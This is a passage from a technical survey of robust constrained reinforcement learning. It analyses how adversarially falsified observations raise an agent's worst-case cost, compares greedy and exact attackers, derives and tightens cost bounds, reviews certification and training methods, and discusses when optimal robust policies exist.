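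The method extends to an agent with a finite memory if the adversary can track what the memory contains. The adversary's state is then the pair of the true state and the memory content. For example, the vehicle that sees its costs, goes on "clear", and waits forever after its first cost needs a memory with two settings, "running" and "stopped". Let $m$ be the worst-case cost before a junction while the vehicle is still running. At a blocked junction the adversary can cause a cost of 1 at once, and at a clear one the vehicle can only move on to the next junction, so $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9m)$. This gives $m \approx 0.91$, a little below the budget of 1, because the first blocked junction may come late.

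*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) calls the true worst case practically impossible to evaluate, partly because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Value iteration avoids that growth by storing one number per state. But it is practical only when there are few enough states to iterate over, and a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings has too many.

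### Three adversaries at the junction

Replacing $c$ with $r$ in the operator gives the reward-maximising adversary, and also replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the reward-minimising one. Some deterministic memoryless adversary always achieves the worst case, so only four adversaries need to be checked at the two-lie junction.

| Report when clear | Report when blocked | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
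| clear | blocked | 6 | 1 |
| clear | clear | 10 | 5 |
| blocked | clear | 6 | 5 |
| blocked | blocked | 2 | 1 |

A tester who searches for the attack that reduces reward the most will find the one in the last row, under which the vehicle stays within budget throughout. Violating the budget takes a different attack, and searching for the largest loss of reward leads away from it.

The third row is more troubling for anyone who monitors a vehicle in use, because an adversary that swaps the two reports multiplies the cost by five without changing the average reward. The swap meets Liu and colleagues' definitions of both an "effective" attack, which raises the cost, and a "stealthy" one, which does not lower the reward.

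Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) write in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that attack-driven training typically involves learning an adversary that minimises the agent's return. When the agent has a cost budget, the search for an adversary has to target the cost as well.

### Why a gain in reward is a warning

Liu and colleagues use tempting policies to explain why an attack that raises the reward can be dangerous. A policy is tempting if it exceeds the budget but would earn more reward under true reports than the best policy within the budget.

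Their Proposition 1 applies this to attacks. When a memoryless adversary $\nu$ reports $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$, the agent chooses actions with probabilities $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. An agent that saw the true state could use the same probabilities, so the adversary can only produce behaviour that the agent could have chosen without an attack. If $\pi$ was optimal and the attack raises its reward, the resulting behaviour is tempting, and its cost must exceed $\kappa$. At the two-lie junction, the rise in reward from 6 to 10 therefore proves a violation without any calculation of cost.

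The proposition requires a perturbation set large enough for some attack to raise the reward. In the false-alarm version, no attack can do so because the adversary must report blocked junctions truthfully, and the policy's cost stays at 1. The proposition also requires an optimal policy, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Suppose a cautious vehicle goes with probability 0.2 on "clear" and never on "blocked". An adversary that always reports "clear" doubles the vehicle's reward from 1 to 2, but the cost rises only from 0 to 1 and stays within the budget.

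Behaviour can also be over budget without being tempting. Under the swap, the vehicle earns no more than 6, so its behaviour is not tempting, but it is still far over budget. Nor does maximising the reward maximise the cost in general. The two coincide at the junction because going is the only action that brings any reward or cost. If the vehicle could also swerve into a fence, for a large cost and no reward, only the cost-maximising adversary would have a reason to induce that action.

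### Attacks that assume only one lie

For agents with continuous states and neural networks, Liu and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a shortcut. It uses a critic, a learned estimate of $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Their cost-maximising attack reports

$$\nu_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

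The trouble is that $Q_c^{\pi}$ describes the policy without any attack. The formula chooses each lie as if every later report would be true.

The greedy attack is the first step of policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current adversary's values and switching to the best reports under those values. The attack starts from an honest adversary and switches once. If the truth is always a permitted report, the critic is accurate, and the search finds the best report, this switch cannot lower the cost, but it may not reach the maximum. One switch is enough in the junction example because the vehicle's actions don't affect the next junction.

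A two-stage journey shows the difference. A vehicle starts at a fork. The motorway is open, and taking it costs 0.5 and ends the trip. The side road is free but leads to a blocked junction, where entering costs 10, waiting costs nothing, and both end the trip. At the fork, the vehicle takes the motorway if the report is "open" and the side road if it is "closed". At the junction, it enters if the report is "clear" and waits if it is "blocked". The adversary may falsify the report in both places, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the budget is 1 as before.

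| Adversary | Report at the fork | Report at the junction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | open | blocked (never reached) | 0.5 |
| greedy | open | clear (never reached) | 0.5 |
| exact | closed | clear | 9 |

The greedy adversary values the motorway at 0.5 and the side road at 0, because a vehicle that received true reports at the junction would wait there. It therefore tells the truth at the fork, and the vehicle never reaches the junction, where the adversary would have lied. A second round of policy iteration corrects this by using values that include the lie at the junction. The side road is then worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the adversary, so it lies at the fork as well. Value iteration finds the same answer in two rounds. Raising the cost of a crash from 10 to 1,000 would raise the worst case to 900 but leave the greedy result at 0.5, so the greedy result does not bound the worst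 case.

This affects the guarantee in Remark 1 of the paper by Liu and colleagues that a policy within budget under the cost-maximising attacker is within budget under every permitted adversary. The guarantee holds for the exact maximiser, but the proof of Lemma 3 defines the attacker by the greedy formula and then treats its reports as attaining the maximum in the worst-case cost operator, which would require a critic for the policy under attack. The derivation above shows that the lemma is sound, but the guarantee does not hold for the greedy attacker. The vehicle at the fork stays within budget under that attacker, although its worst-case cost is nine times the budget.

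There is some sign of the gap in their experiments. Against an ordinarily trained car that had to drive in a circle, the cost-maximising attack caused an average cost of about 39 per episode and the reward-maximising attack about 89. An exact cost maximiser could not lose to another adversary on the total it maximises. (The experiments count undiscounted costs, which could account for part of the difference.)

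Zhang and colleagues warned in 2020 that critic-based attacks fail if the critic is badly trained or if its gradients point the search in the wrong direction. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) constructs an MDP in which another shortcut, making the agent's best action as unlikely as possible, fails to find the worst adversary.

A stronger alternative is to train a second network to solve the adversary's MDP by reinforcement learning. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues does this for reward, using a method that needs no access to the inside of the agent's network. On a simulated four-legged robot, the trained adversary cut the average reward from 5,687 to −872, whereas a critic-based attack only cut it to 4,934. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the best adversary. The same training with cost as the adversary's reward would search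 for budget violations. Any attack it finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost, so the method can show that a policy is unsafe but not that it is safe.

### Maximising over actions

Another approach estimates the worst case without building an attacker. It starts from the fact that a report can do harm only through the action it elicits. For a deterministic policy, which maps each report to one action $\pi(\tilde{s})$, the actions that an adversary can elicit in state $s$ are

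$$\Omega(s) = \{\, a : \pi(\tilde{s}) = a \text{ for some } \tilde{s} \in B(s) \,\}.$$

Xu and colleagues use this set in the operator at the centre of TCRL, their training method from 2026:

$$(\Gamma Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q(s',a').$$

At the operator's fixed point, the worst-case cost from state $s$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$ over the actions in $\Omega(s)$. For a deterministic policy, this equals $V^*(s)$ because choosing a report is equivalent to choosing the action it elicits. Unlike the greedy attack, the operator accounts for a possible false report at every future step.

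The equality fails for policies that randomise. If $\Omega(s)$ contains every action that has some chance of following a permitted report, the maximum lets the adversary choose the result of the agent's random draw. At the false-alarm junction, the vehicle goes with probability 0.2 when the report is "blocked". The policy's worst-case cost is 1, but going is among the possible actions at every blocked junction, so the operator gives 5. Relying on that value would mean rejecting a policy that meets its budget. Xu and colleagues define the operator for deterministic policies but train Gaussian ones, which add random noise to an average action computed by a network.

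Finding $\Omega(s)$ exactly is hard when the policy is a neural network. Xu and colleagues instead use convex relaxation, which works through the network layer by layer and finds an interval certain to contain its output for every input in the ball. The interval may include actions that no permitted report elicits. A maximum over too many actions can only be too high, so replacing $\Omega$ with this larger set gives an upper limit on the worst-case cost, which is the kind that could establish safety. The appendix to the TCRL paper calls it a "lower bound", which is the wrong way round. (In practice a trained network estimates $Q$, and its errors can go either way, so the estimate is not a strict limit of any kind.)

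The printed training loss contains a more serious slip. To train the network for $Q$, the paper sets the target

$$c_t + \gamma \min_{a' \in \Omega(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

with a minimum where the operator has a maximum. The appendix's proof that the operator contracts also has a minimum. The proof works either way, since both versions contract, but they lead to different fixed points. With the minimum, the network learns the cost under an adversary that tries to keep the agent safe from the next step onwards.

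In the two-lie junction, the adversary can make a vehicle that goes on "clear" and waits on "blocked" take either action in either state, and the vehicle's worst-case cost is 5. Computing $Q$ with the minimum treats the vehicle as waiting at every later junction, so the only cost left is 1 for entering a blocked junction at the first step. The average over the two starting states is then 0.5, even if the adversary picks the worst first action, as the paper's formula for the worst-case value requires. The vehicle would therefore appear to meet a budget of 1.

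The minimum probably comes from an earlier paper, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which defines an operator of the same form for an adversary that lowers reward. Both the minimum and the phrase "lower bound" are correct there. The pseudocode for TCRL selects "the worst action" for the next state, which suggests that the minimum in the loss is a misprint for a maximum. Implementations of the method should use the maximum.

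Although TCRL is meant to defend against linked perturbations, its operator ignores the previous perturbation, $p$. An exact calculation would carry $p$ along as part of the state:

$$W(s,p) = \max_{p'} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + p') \Big[ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s',p') \Big],$$

where the new perturbation $p'$ must satisfy $\|p'\| \le \epsilon$ and $\|p' - p\| \le \bar{\epsilon}$. If the limit $\bar{\epsilon}$ itself changes over time, as it does in TCRL, it has to become part of the state too.

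The TCRL operator's fixed point is still an upper bound for linked adversaries, and how loose it is depends on the link. Suppose the junction's states are 0 for clear and 1 for blocked, and the adversary starts with no perturbation. Hiding a blocked junction takes a perturbation of −1. If perturbations can change by up to 1 per step, the adversary can still report "clear" every time, and the cost of the vehicle that goes only on "clear" reaches the full 5. If they can change by only 0.5, the adversary can never misreport the state, because its first change would have to produce a state halfway between clear and blocked, and there isn't one. The true worst-case cost is then 0, but the operator still gives 5.

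## Bounding the worst-case cost from how much a policy varies

False reports can do harm only if the agent acts differently because of them. For example, a vehicle that goes with probability 0.2 regardless of the report has a cost of 1 under every adversary. A policy that reacts only slightly to false reports should be partly protected, and several papers use this idea to derive an upper limit on the added cost. Computing the limit requires only a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities vary, without iterating over states or searching for an attack. In long tasks, though, most of these limits are too high to be useful.

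### Measuring the variation

The total variation distance between two action distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let $\delta$ now stand for the largest such distance that a permitted report can cause:

$$\delta = \max_{s}\,\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The vehicle that always goes on "clear" and goes with probability 0.2 on "blocked" has $\delta = 0.8$.

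Liu and colleagues bound this number by a product of two factors. They assume that the policy is Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving the report by a distance $d$ changes the action distribution by at most $Ld$. The variation within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is then at most $L\epsilon$. $L$ describes the policy and is small when the policy is smooth, while $\epsilon$ describes the adversary. The bounds below hold whether $\delta$ is the exact maximum or the upper limit $L\epsilon$.

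If a false report moves a Gaussian policy's mean action by $d$ and leaves the standard deviation $\sigma$ unchanged, the total variation distance between the two action distributions is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For small shifts this is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$, so $\delta = 0.01$ lets the mean move by only 2.5% of a standard deviation. For a deterministic policy, any two different actions have a distance of 1, however similar they are. Switching off the random noise at deployment therefore raises $\delta$ to 1 unless the action is constant across each perturbation set.

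### The effect of a single lie

Suppose that the adversary lies once, in state $s$, and tells the truth from then on. Since $Q_c^{\pi}$ gives the expected cost of an action when all later reports are true, the lie changes the expected cost by

$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(a \mid s)\big]\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Liu and colleagues bound the two parts separately. The absolute differences in probability add up to at most $2L\epsilon$. For $Q_c^{\pi}$, they let the cost depend on the state that the agent enters, and write $C$ for the highest cost of one step and $p_s$ for the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from $s$. The current step then has an expected cost of at most $p_s C$, and all later steps together cost at most $\gamma C/(1-\gamma)$. This gives their Theorem 2, in which $\tilde{V}_c$ is the cost with the one lie:

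$$\tilde{V}_c(s) - V_c^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2L\epsilon\Big(p_s C + \frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary. A false observation moves at most $\delta$ of probability from some actions to others. In the worst case, it moves all of this from the action with the lowest $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ to the action with the highest, so the expected value of $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ changes by at most $\delta\,[\max_a Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)]$. Costs are never negative, so this is at most half the bound in the theorem.

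Liu and colleagues read the term $p_s$ as a reason for a safe policy to stay far from unsafe states. This is good advice, but distance hardly affects the bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing $p_s$ from 1 to 0 lowers the bracket from $100C$ to $99C$, because the other term allows for the highest cost at every later step. Distance would matter more if the bound accounted for the time before the agent can incur a cost. For example, if no sequence of actions can incur a cost for the next 50 steps, $Q_c^{\pi}$ is at most $0.99^{50} \times 100C$, or about $61C$.

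The bound is also much larger than the true increase at the junction. When the junction is blocked, one lie raises the expected cost by 0.8, while the theorem's bound on the increase is $2 \times 0.8 \times (1 + 9) = 16$.

### Lies throughout a run

Theorem 3 covers an adversary that may lie at every step. If the policy meets the budget $\kappa$ under true reports, then under any permitted adversary

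$$V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) \;\le\; \kappa + 2L\epsilon C\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The last bracket is again the worst effect of a single false observation. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up these effects over the run, and the term with $(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for the attack leading the agent to states it would not otherwise visit.

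Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 1$ and the unsafe-entry probability is 1. The total cost of any policy is then at most 100. The bound adds about 28 to the budget at $\delta = 0.001$ and about 992 at $\delta = 0.01$. The added amount passes 100 at $\delta \approx 0.0025$, so the bound is uninformative for larger $\delta$.

A bound is normally called tight if some problem reaches it, which has to be shown with an example. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight because the added term vanishes when $\epsilon$ or $L$ goes to zero. This shows only that the bounds are correct when there is no attack, since a term a thousand times larger would also vanish there.

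Much of the excess comes from the proof. It uses a general inequality from constrained policy optimisation, a training method for CMDPs, that compares two policies by averaging over the states one of them visits. Here the average is over states visited without an attack, so the inequality needs an extra term for the states the attack leads to. The proof then replaces the average with a maximum over all states, which makes the extra term unnecessary, but keeps the term anyway. The proof also has $2\gamma$ where the printed theorem has $4\gamma$. The theorem is still valid with $4\gamma$, but using $2\gamma$ would reduce 992 to about 596.

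A simpler derivation adds the lies one at a time. Let $D_k$ be the expected cost if the adversary attacks for the first $k$ steps and is honest afterwards. $D_0$ is the cost under true reports, and $D_k$ approaches the cost under the full attack as $k$ grows. The difference $D_{k+1} - D_k$ is the effect of a single lie at the state reached in step $k$, discounted by $\gamma^k$. Adding up all the differences gives

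$$V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) - V_c^{\pi}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \circ \nu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid \nu(s_t)) - \pi(a \mid s_t)\big]\, Q_c^{\pi}(s_t,a)\Big].$$

This is the performance-difference identity, which Andam and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). In the example with the fork and the motorway, the lie at the fork contributes −0.5 and the lie at the junction contributes 9, for a total of 8.5.

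Each lie contributes at most $\delta C/(1-\gamma)$ before discounting, and the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The added cost is therefore at most

$$\frac{\delta C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is 10 at $\delta = 0.001$ and 100 at $\delta = 0.01$.

### Coupling the attacked and unattacked runs

This linear bound is still too high because it adds the worst-case future cost for every wrong action, although that cost should be counted only once. We can correct this by comparing two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one receiving true reports and one under attack.

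While the copies are in the same state, their action distributions overlap by at least $1-\delta$. The random draws can then be paired so that both copies take the same action with at least that probability. If they do, they incur the same cost, and sharing the environment's randomness moves them to the same next state. After the draw at step $t$, the copies have taken identical actions throughout with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{t+1}$. Once they separate, the attacked copy can cost at most $C$ more per step. Hence the added cost is at most

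$$C\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[1 - (1-\delta)^{t+1}\big] = \frac{\delta C}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)} .$$

This is about 9.1 at $\delta = 0.001$ and about 50 at $\delta = 0.01$.

A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to ending the run with 1% probability after each step. The factor $\delta/(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)$ is the probability that the copies separate before the run ends, and $C/(1-\gamma)$ is the maximum expected cost from that point on. At $\delta = 0.01$, the copies separate in about half of all runs. The bound reaches 100 only at $\delta = 1$.

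The coupling bound is tight, meaning that no bound that uses only $\delta$, $C$ and $\gamma$ can be lower. A two-state example shows this. In the safe state, "stay" costs nothing, while "leave" costs $C$ and takes the agent to a trap where every action costs $C$ forever. The policy always stays when the report is "safe" and leaves with probability $\delta$ when the report is "trap". An adversary that always reports "trap" adds exactly the amount in the formula.

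*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same expression for a different problem. The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's predicted value can be off when the model of transitions and rewards is slightly wrong. An attack on the observations has the same effect as such a model error, changing the next-state probabilities by at most $2\delta$ in total and the expected cost of a step by at most $\delta C$. With these values, the paper's theorem gives the coupling bound, and the older version of the lemma gives $\delta C/(1-\gamma)^2$. The paper attributes the older version's looseness to a recursion that counts the same share of probability as misplaced again at every step, so that the total eventually exceeds 1.

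### What the bounds leave out

The table shows each bound on the added cost. The last column is for the junction, where the policy's cost rises from 1 to 5 in the worst case, so the exact added cost is 4. The exact values in the other two columns are for the trap.

| | $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.001$ | $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ | Junction: $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
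| Theorem 3 | 28 | 992 | 4,768 |
| Linear bound | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Coupling bound | 9.1 | 50 | 9.8 |
| Exact added cost | 9.1 | 50 | 4 |

Even the coupling bound is useless at the junction, because total cost can never exceed $C/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so a policy that already costs 1 cannot cost more than 9 extra anyway. The bound is loose because it treats every wrong action as a step into the trap, whereas a wrong action at the junction costs at most 1 and does not affect the next junction.

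The performance-difference identity can take this into account. $Q_c^{\pi}$ differs between going and waiting by 1 at a blocked junction and by 0 at a clear one. Half of all junctions are blocked, so the added cost is at most $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 4$, and this bound is exact. In larger problems, a trained critic could estimate these differences, but the result would no longer be guaranteed.

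The false-alarm version is harder for any bound based on variation alone, because neither $\delta$ nor $L$ measures whether the change in behaviour is dangerous. The adversary may still report "blocked" at a clear junction, so $\delta$ is still 0.8 and every bound in the last column stays the same. But the exact added cost is 0, because the only permitted lie makes the vehicle wait.

A designer can also use the coupling bound in reverse, to find how much variation a budget permits. If the policy's cost under true reports is below the budget by a margin $m$, the bound guarantees safety when

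$$\delta \le \frac{m(1-\gamma)^2}{C - \gamma(1-\gamma)m}.$$

If a vehicle in the two-lie junction never goes when the report is "blocked", its cost under true reports is 0 and $m = 1$. The formula then limits its probability of going when the report is "clear" to about 1.1%, whereas the exact calculation allows 20%.

### The corresponding bound on lost reward

The bounds on cost follow an earlier one on reward. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues states that, from any starting state, the worst adversary reduces a policy's reward by at most

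$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, R\,\delta ,$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute reward of any step. It uses the same kind of inequality as Theorem 3, but it is linear in $\delta$ and has no term for unsafe states.

Andam and colleagues found that the theorem's proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. The corrected bound is $2R\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. They call the error minor, and it is numerically small: at $\gamma = 0.99$, correcting it raises the multiplier of $R\delta$ from 19,802 to 20,000. But the original theorem is false as stated. Suppose the trap example gives a reward of 1 for staying in the safe state and −1 for leaving it and for every step in the trap, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The total discounted reward is 10 under true reports and about 9.802 under attack. The loss of 0.198 exceeds the original bound of 0.182 but is within the corrected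 bound of 0.200.

The corrected constant is twice the one in the linear cost bound because rewards can be negative, so one step can make a difference of $2R$ instead of $C$.

Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum variation over all states with an average over the states that the agent visits under true reports. The same change works for cost. Exchanging the attacked and unattacked policies in the performance-difference identity gives an added cost of at most

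$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\big[\delta(s)\big],$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the largest variation at state $s$ and $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted share of time spent there without an attack. A tester can sample these states in ordinary runs. A policy that varies sharply only in states it rarely visits gets a much lower bound, and the bound holds even if the attack leads the agent to those states.

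### Certifying that an agent never enters an unsafe state

If a rule forbids unsafe states altogether, one can trace the consequences of each false report instead of assuming the worst, as Wu and colleagues do for simulated driving. Given a trained policy, they look for the largest radius $\epsilon^*$ at which no sequence of image perturbations can bring the car to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm, TASC, returns a radius guaranteed to be no larger than $\epsilon^*$.

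The agent consists of two neural networks. One infers the positions of other vehicles from an image, and the other estimates the value of each action from those positions. TASC tries a list of increasing radii, and for each radius it builds a tree of possible futures:

1. It computes a range that contains every position the first network could infer from a permitted image. For limits on each pixel it uses α,β-CROWN, a tool that bounds the outputs of a neural network. For limits on ordinary distance it uses median smoothing, which takes the median of many predictions on noisy copies of the image.
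2. It bounds the second network's value for each action over that range, and keeps every action that could come out highest.
3. It simulates each of these actions from the true state and repeats the process from the states that follow.
4. If the tree contains an unsafe state, it returns the previous radius. Otherwise it certifies the current radius and tries the next one.

The computed ranges may be too wide, in which case the tree includes actions that no permitted image could cause. TASC can therefore fail to certify a safe radius, but it cannot certify an unsafe one. If the sets of actions are exact, the certified radius falls short of $\epsilon^*$ by no more than the gap between neighbouring radii on the list.

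Wu and colleagues certified policies over 5, 10 and 15 steps in three scenarios: a one-way highway, a two-way road and a highway exit. The full tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, but few actions remain after the second stage. TASC explored less than 5% of the nodes at 5 steps, less than 0.01% at 10 and less than 0.001% at 15.

The certificates depended heavily on how the policy was trained. Policies trained without perturbations, or on attacked images in the standard way, had no meaningful certified radius. A hybrid method that uses bounds on the network outputs during training best balanced reward and certified radius. It trains the whole agent against worst-case action values, then trains the position network again against its own worst-case errors.

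The method needs a simulator that can run any action from any state, and transitions must be deterministic. If they were random, the tree would also have to branch on every possible outcome. Each certificate applies to one starting state.

The short horizon is the main obstacle to using such a certificate for a discounted budget. Even if the first fifteen steps incur no cost, later steps can still incur a discounted cost of up to $\gamma^{15}C/(1-\gamma)$. With $C = 1$, that is about 2.1 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but 86 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The same tree would be more useful for a budget over a fixed number of steps. Finding the path with the highest total cost, instead of checking for unsafe states, would give an upper limit on the worst-case cost over that horizon.

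### Certificates for cumulative totals

Recent certificates for longer runs mostly use smoothing, in which the agent adds random noise to every report before acting on it. The noise makes a true report harder to distinguish from a slightly false one, which limits the adversary's influence regardless of the policy network's internal structure. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have large certified radii under smoothing and bounds their expected return under attack.

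The calculation uses a property of normal distributions. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that all the perturbations in an episode, taken together as one vector, have a Euclidean norm of at most $\tau$. An event with probability $P$ without an attack then has a probability of at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(P) + \tau/\sigma)$ under attack, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if 5% of runs exceed some total cost without an attack, and $\tau$ is half of $\sigma$, an attack can raise this share to at most 12.6%.

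Here $\tau$ limits the total perturbation over the whole episode, while the adversary in an SA-CMDP may perturb every report by up to $\epsilon$. Over 100 steps, perturbations of size $\epsilon$ have a combined size of $10\epsilon$. A certificate for a total of $\tau$ therefore covers only $\tau/10$ per step over 100 steps, and less per step on longer tasks.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend smoothing to risk-averse agents. They certify a lower bound on the exponential utility $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$ of the total reward $X$, with $\beta < 0$. This utility is lower than the average of $X$ when $X$ varies from run to run. Their method uses convex optimisation to find the lowest utility among all distributions over runs within a certain distance of the unattacked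 one, and estimates the result from sampled runs at a 99% confidence level.

The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on smoothed policies, including that of Kumar and colleagues (2021), who proved that a general attack can be reduced to one that uses its whole allowance at the first step.

The certificates also depend on the size of the noise. For perturbations limited by the sum of their absolute values, the permitted total variation distance between distributions is $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\epsilon$ is now the allowance for the whole episode. In a simulated moon landing, Li and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and allowances of up to 1. The permitted distance is already 0.68 at an allowance of 0.1 and 0.95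 at 0.2, so certificates for larger allowances can be little better than the worst possible outcome. More noise would improve the certificates but make the agent's observations worse. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified values, especially for large allowances, but too much risk aversion lowered them again.

Both papers certify reward, but a cost is also a bounded total, so replacing the reward with the negative of the cost turns a lower limit on reward into an upper limit on cost. The exponential version would be especially useful because it also limits the share of very costly runs. If a certificate guarantees that $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{X}] \le 1$ for the total cost $X$, then at most $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of runs can cost 5 or more. An ordinary budget of 1 on the expected cost only limits that share to 20%.

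### Penalising variation during training

A bound that is too loose to certify a policy can still guide training. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem this way, adding a penalty to the training objective for the largest change in the action distribution within each perturbation set. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so they replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of the KL divergence, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared shift in the mean, so the penalty discourages changes in the network's average action when the report changes slightly.

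Andam and colleagues connect this penalty to two other training methods. Radial minimises the training loss under the worst action probabilities that a false report could cause, and WocaR-RL favours actions with a high worst-case value. For each method, they derive a bound on the lost reward that consists of the method's own objective and the variation penalty. This may explain the earlier observation that adding the penalty makes both methods more robust.

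The penalty usually has a fixed weight, chosen by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint and the weight as its multiplier. In one version, the designer sets the largest share of the reward that an attack may take away, and the weight rises while the bound exceeds that share and falls otherwise.

Such a constraint would be very strict if enforced exactly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that earns the largest reward $R$ at every step has a total of $100R$. Limiting the loss to 10% with a multiplier of 20,000 requires an average variation of at most 0.0005. The training method compromises by dropping the terms for how much the policy changes between updates, taking the largest reward from recent runs, and rescaling the penalty's gradient to match the reward's. These changes kept training stable and led to good results in reward tests, but the final policy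 no longer has the guarantee that motivated the method.

The penalty has a further problem when there is a cost budget, because it discourages both harmless and harmful variation. This does no damage in the two-lie junction, where the vehicle's best worst-case policy is to go with probability 0.2 on every report. In the false-alarm version, however, removing all variation would cut the reward under true reports from 6 to 2 without lowering the worst-case cost. The performance-difference identity suggests a better penalty, which multiplies the variation in each state by the difference in expected cost between the actions available there. Liu and colleagues tested the unweighted KL penalty on agents with a cost constraint, and most still incurred substantial costs under attack.

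## Whether an optimal robust policy exists and what form it takes

The calculations so far measured how much false reports could harm a given policy, but a designer also has to choose the policy. In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every starting state, but with false reports there may be no such policy, even without a budget. For a single starting distribution, every finite model has a best policy, provided that some policy can meet the budget if there is one. The best policy may have to randomise, depend on the past, or both.

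"Optimal" therefore needs two definitions. Let

$$W_r^{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu} V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}(s), \qquad W_c^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\nu} V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(s)$$

be the worst-case reward and cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. A policy $\pi^*$ is statewise optimal if $W_r^{\pi^*}(s) \ge W_r^{\pi}(s)$ for every state $s$ and every policy $\pi$. It is optimal for a starting distribution $\mu$ if it maximises $W_r^{\pi}(\mu)$, the average of $W_r^{\pi}(s)$ over starting states drawn from $\mu$. The adversary sees where the run starts, so it can use the worst attack for each starting state, and this average is the worst-case reward for $\mu$.

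### A three-state counterexample

Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that a statewise optimal policy need not exist. The states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ form a cycle, and the agent can either stay where it is or move to the next state. Moving earns 1 in $S_1$ and nothing elsewhere. Staying earns 1 in $S_2$ and $S_3$ and nothing in $S_1$. The adversary may report any state as any other, and $\gamma = 0.99$, so no policy can earn more than 100. (The transition table printed in the paper's appendix contains errors, but the values given there fit these rules.)

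When reports are true, the best policy moves in $S_1$ and stays in the other two states, which earns 100 from every start. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary reports $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$ and $S_1$ otherwise, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The same kind of attack defeats every deterministic memoryless policy that reacts to reports. Such a policy stays after some report and moves after another, so the adversary can send whichever report leads to the wrong action. The only other deterministic memoryless policies are always staying and always moving.

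The table gives the worst-case reward of five policies that ignore the reports. The first three rows are from the paper, and the last two come from further calculations on the same model.

| Policy, whatever the report | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
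| move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

No deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well as the fair coin from all three states, since always staying is worse from $S_1$ and always moving is worse from every state. Randomising can therefore be necessary even without a budget. The agent randomises here because the adversary can exploit a predictable response to a report, whereas in a CMDP it randomises to use up its budget exactly.

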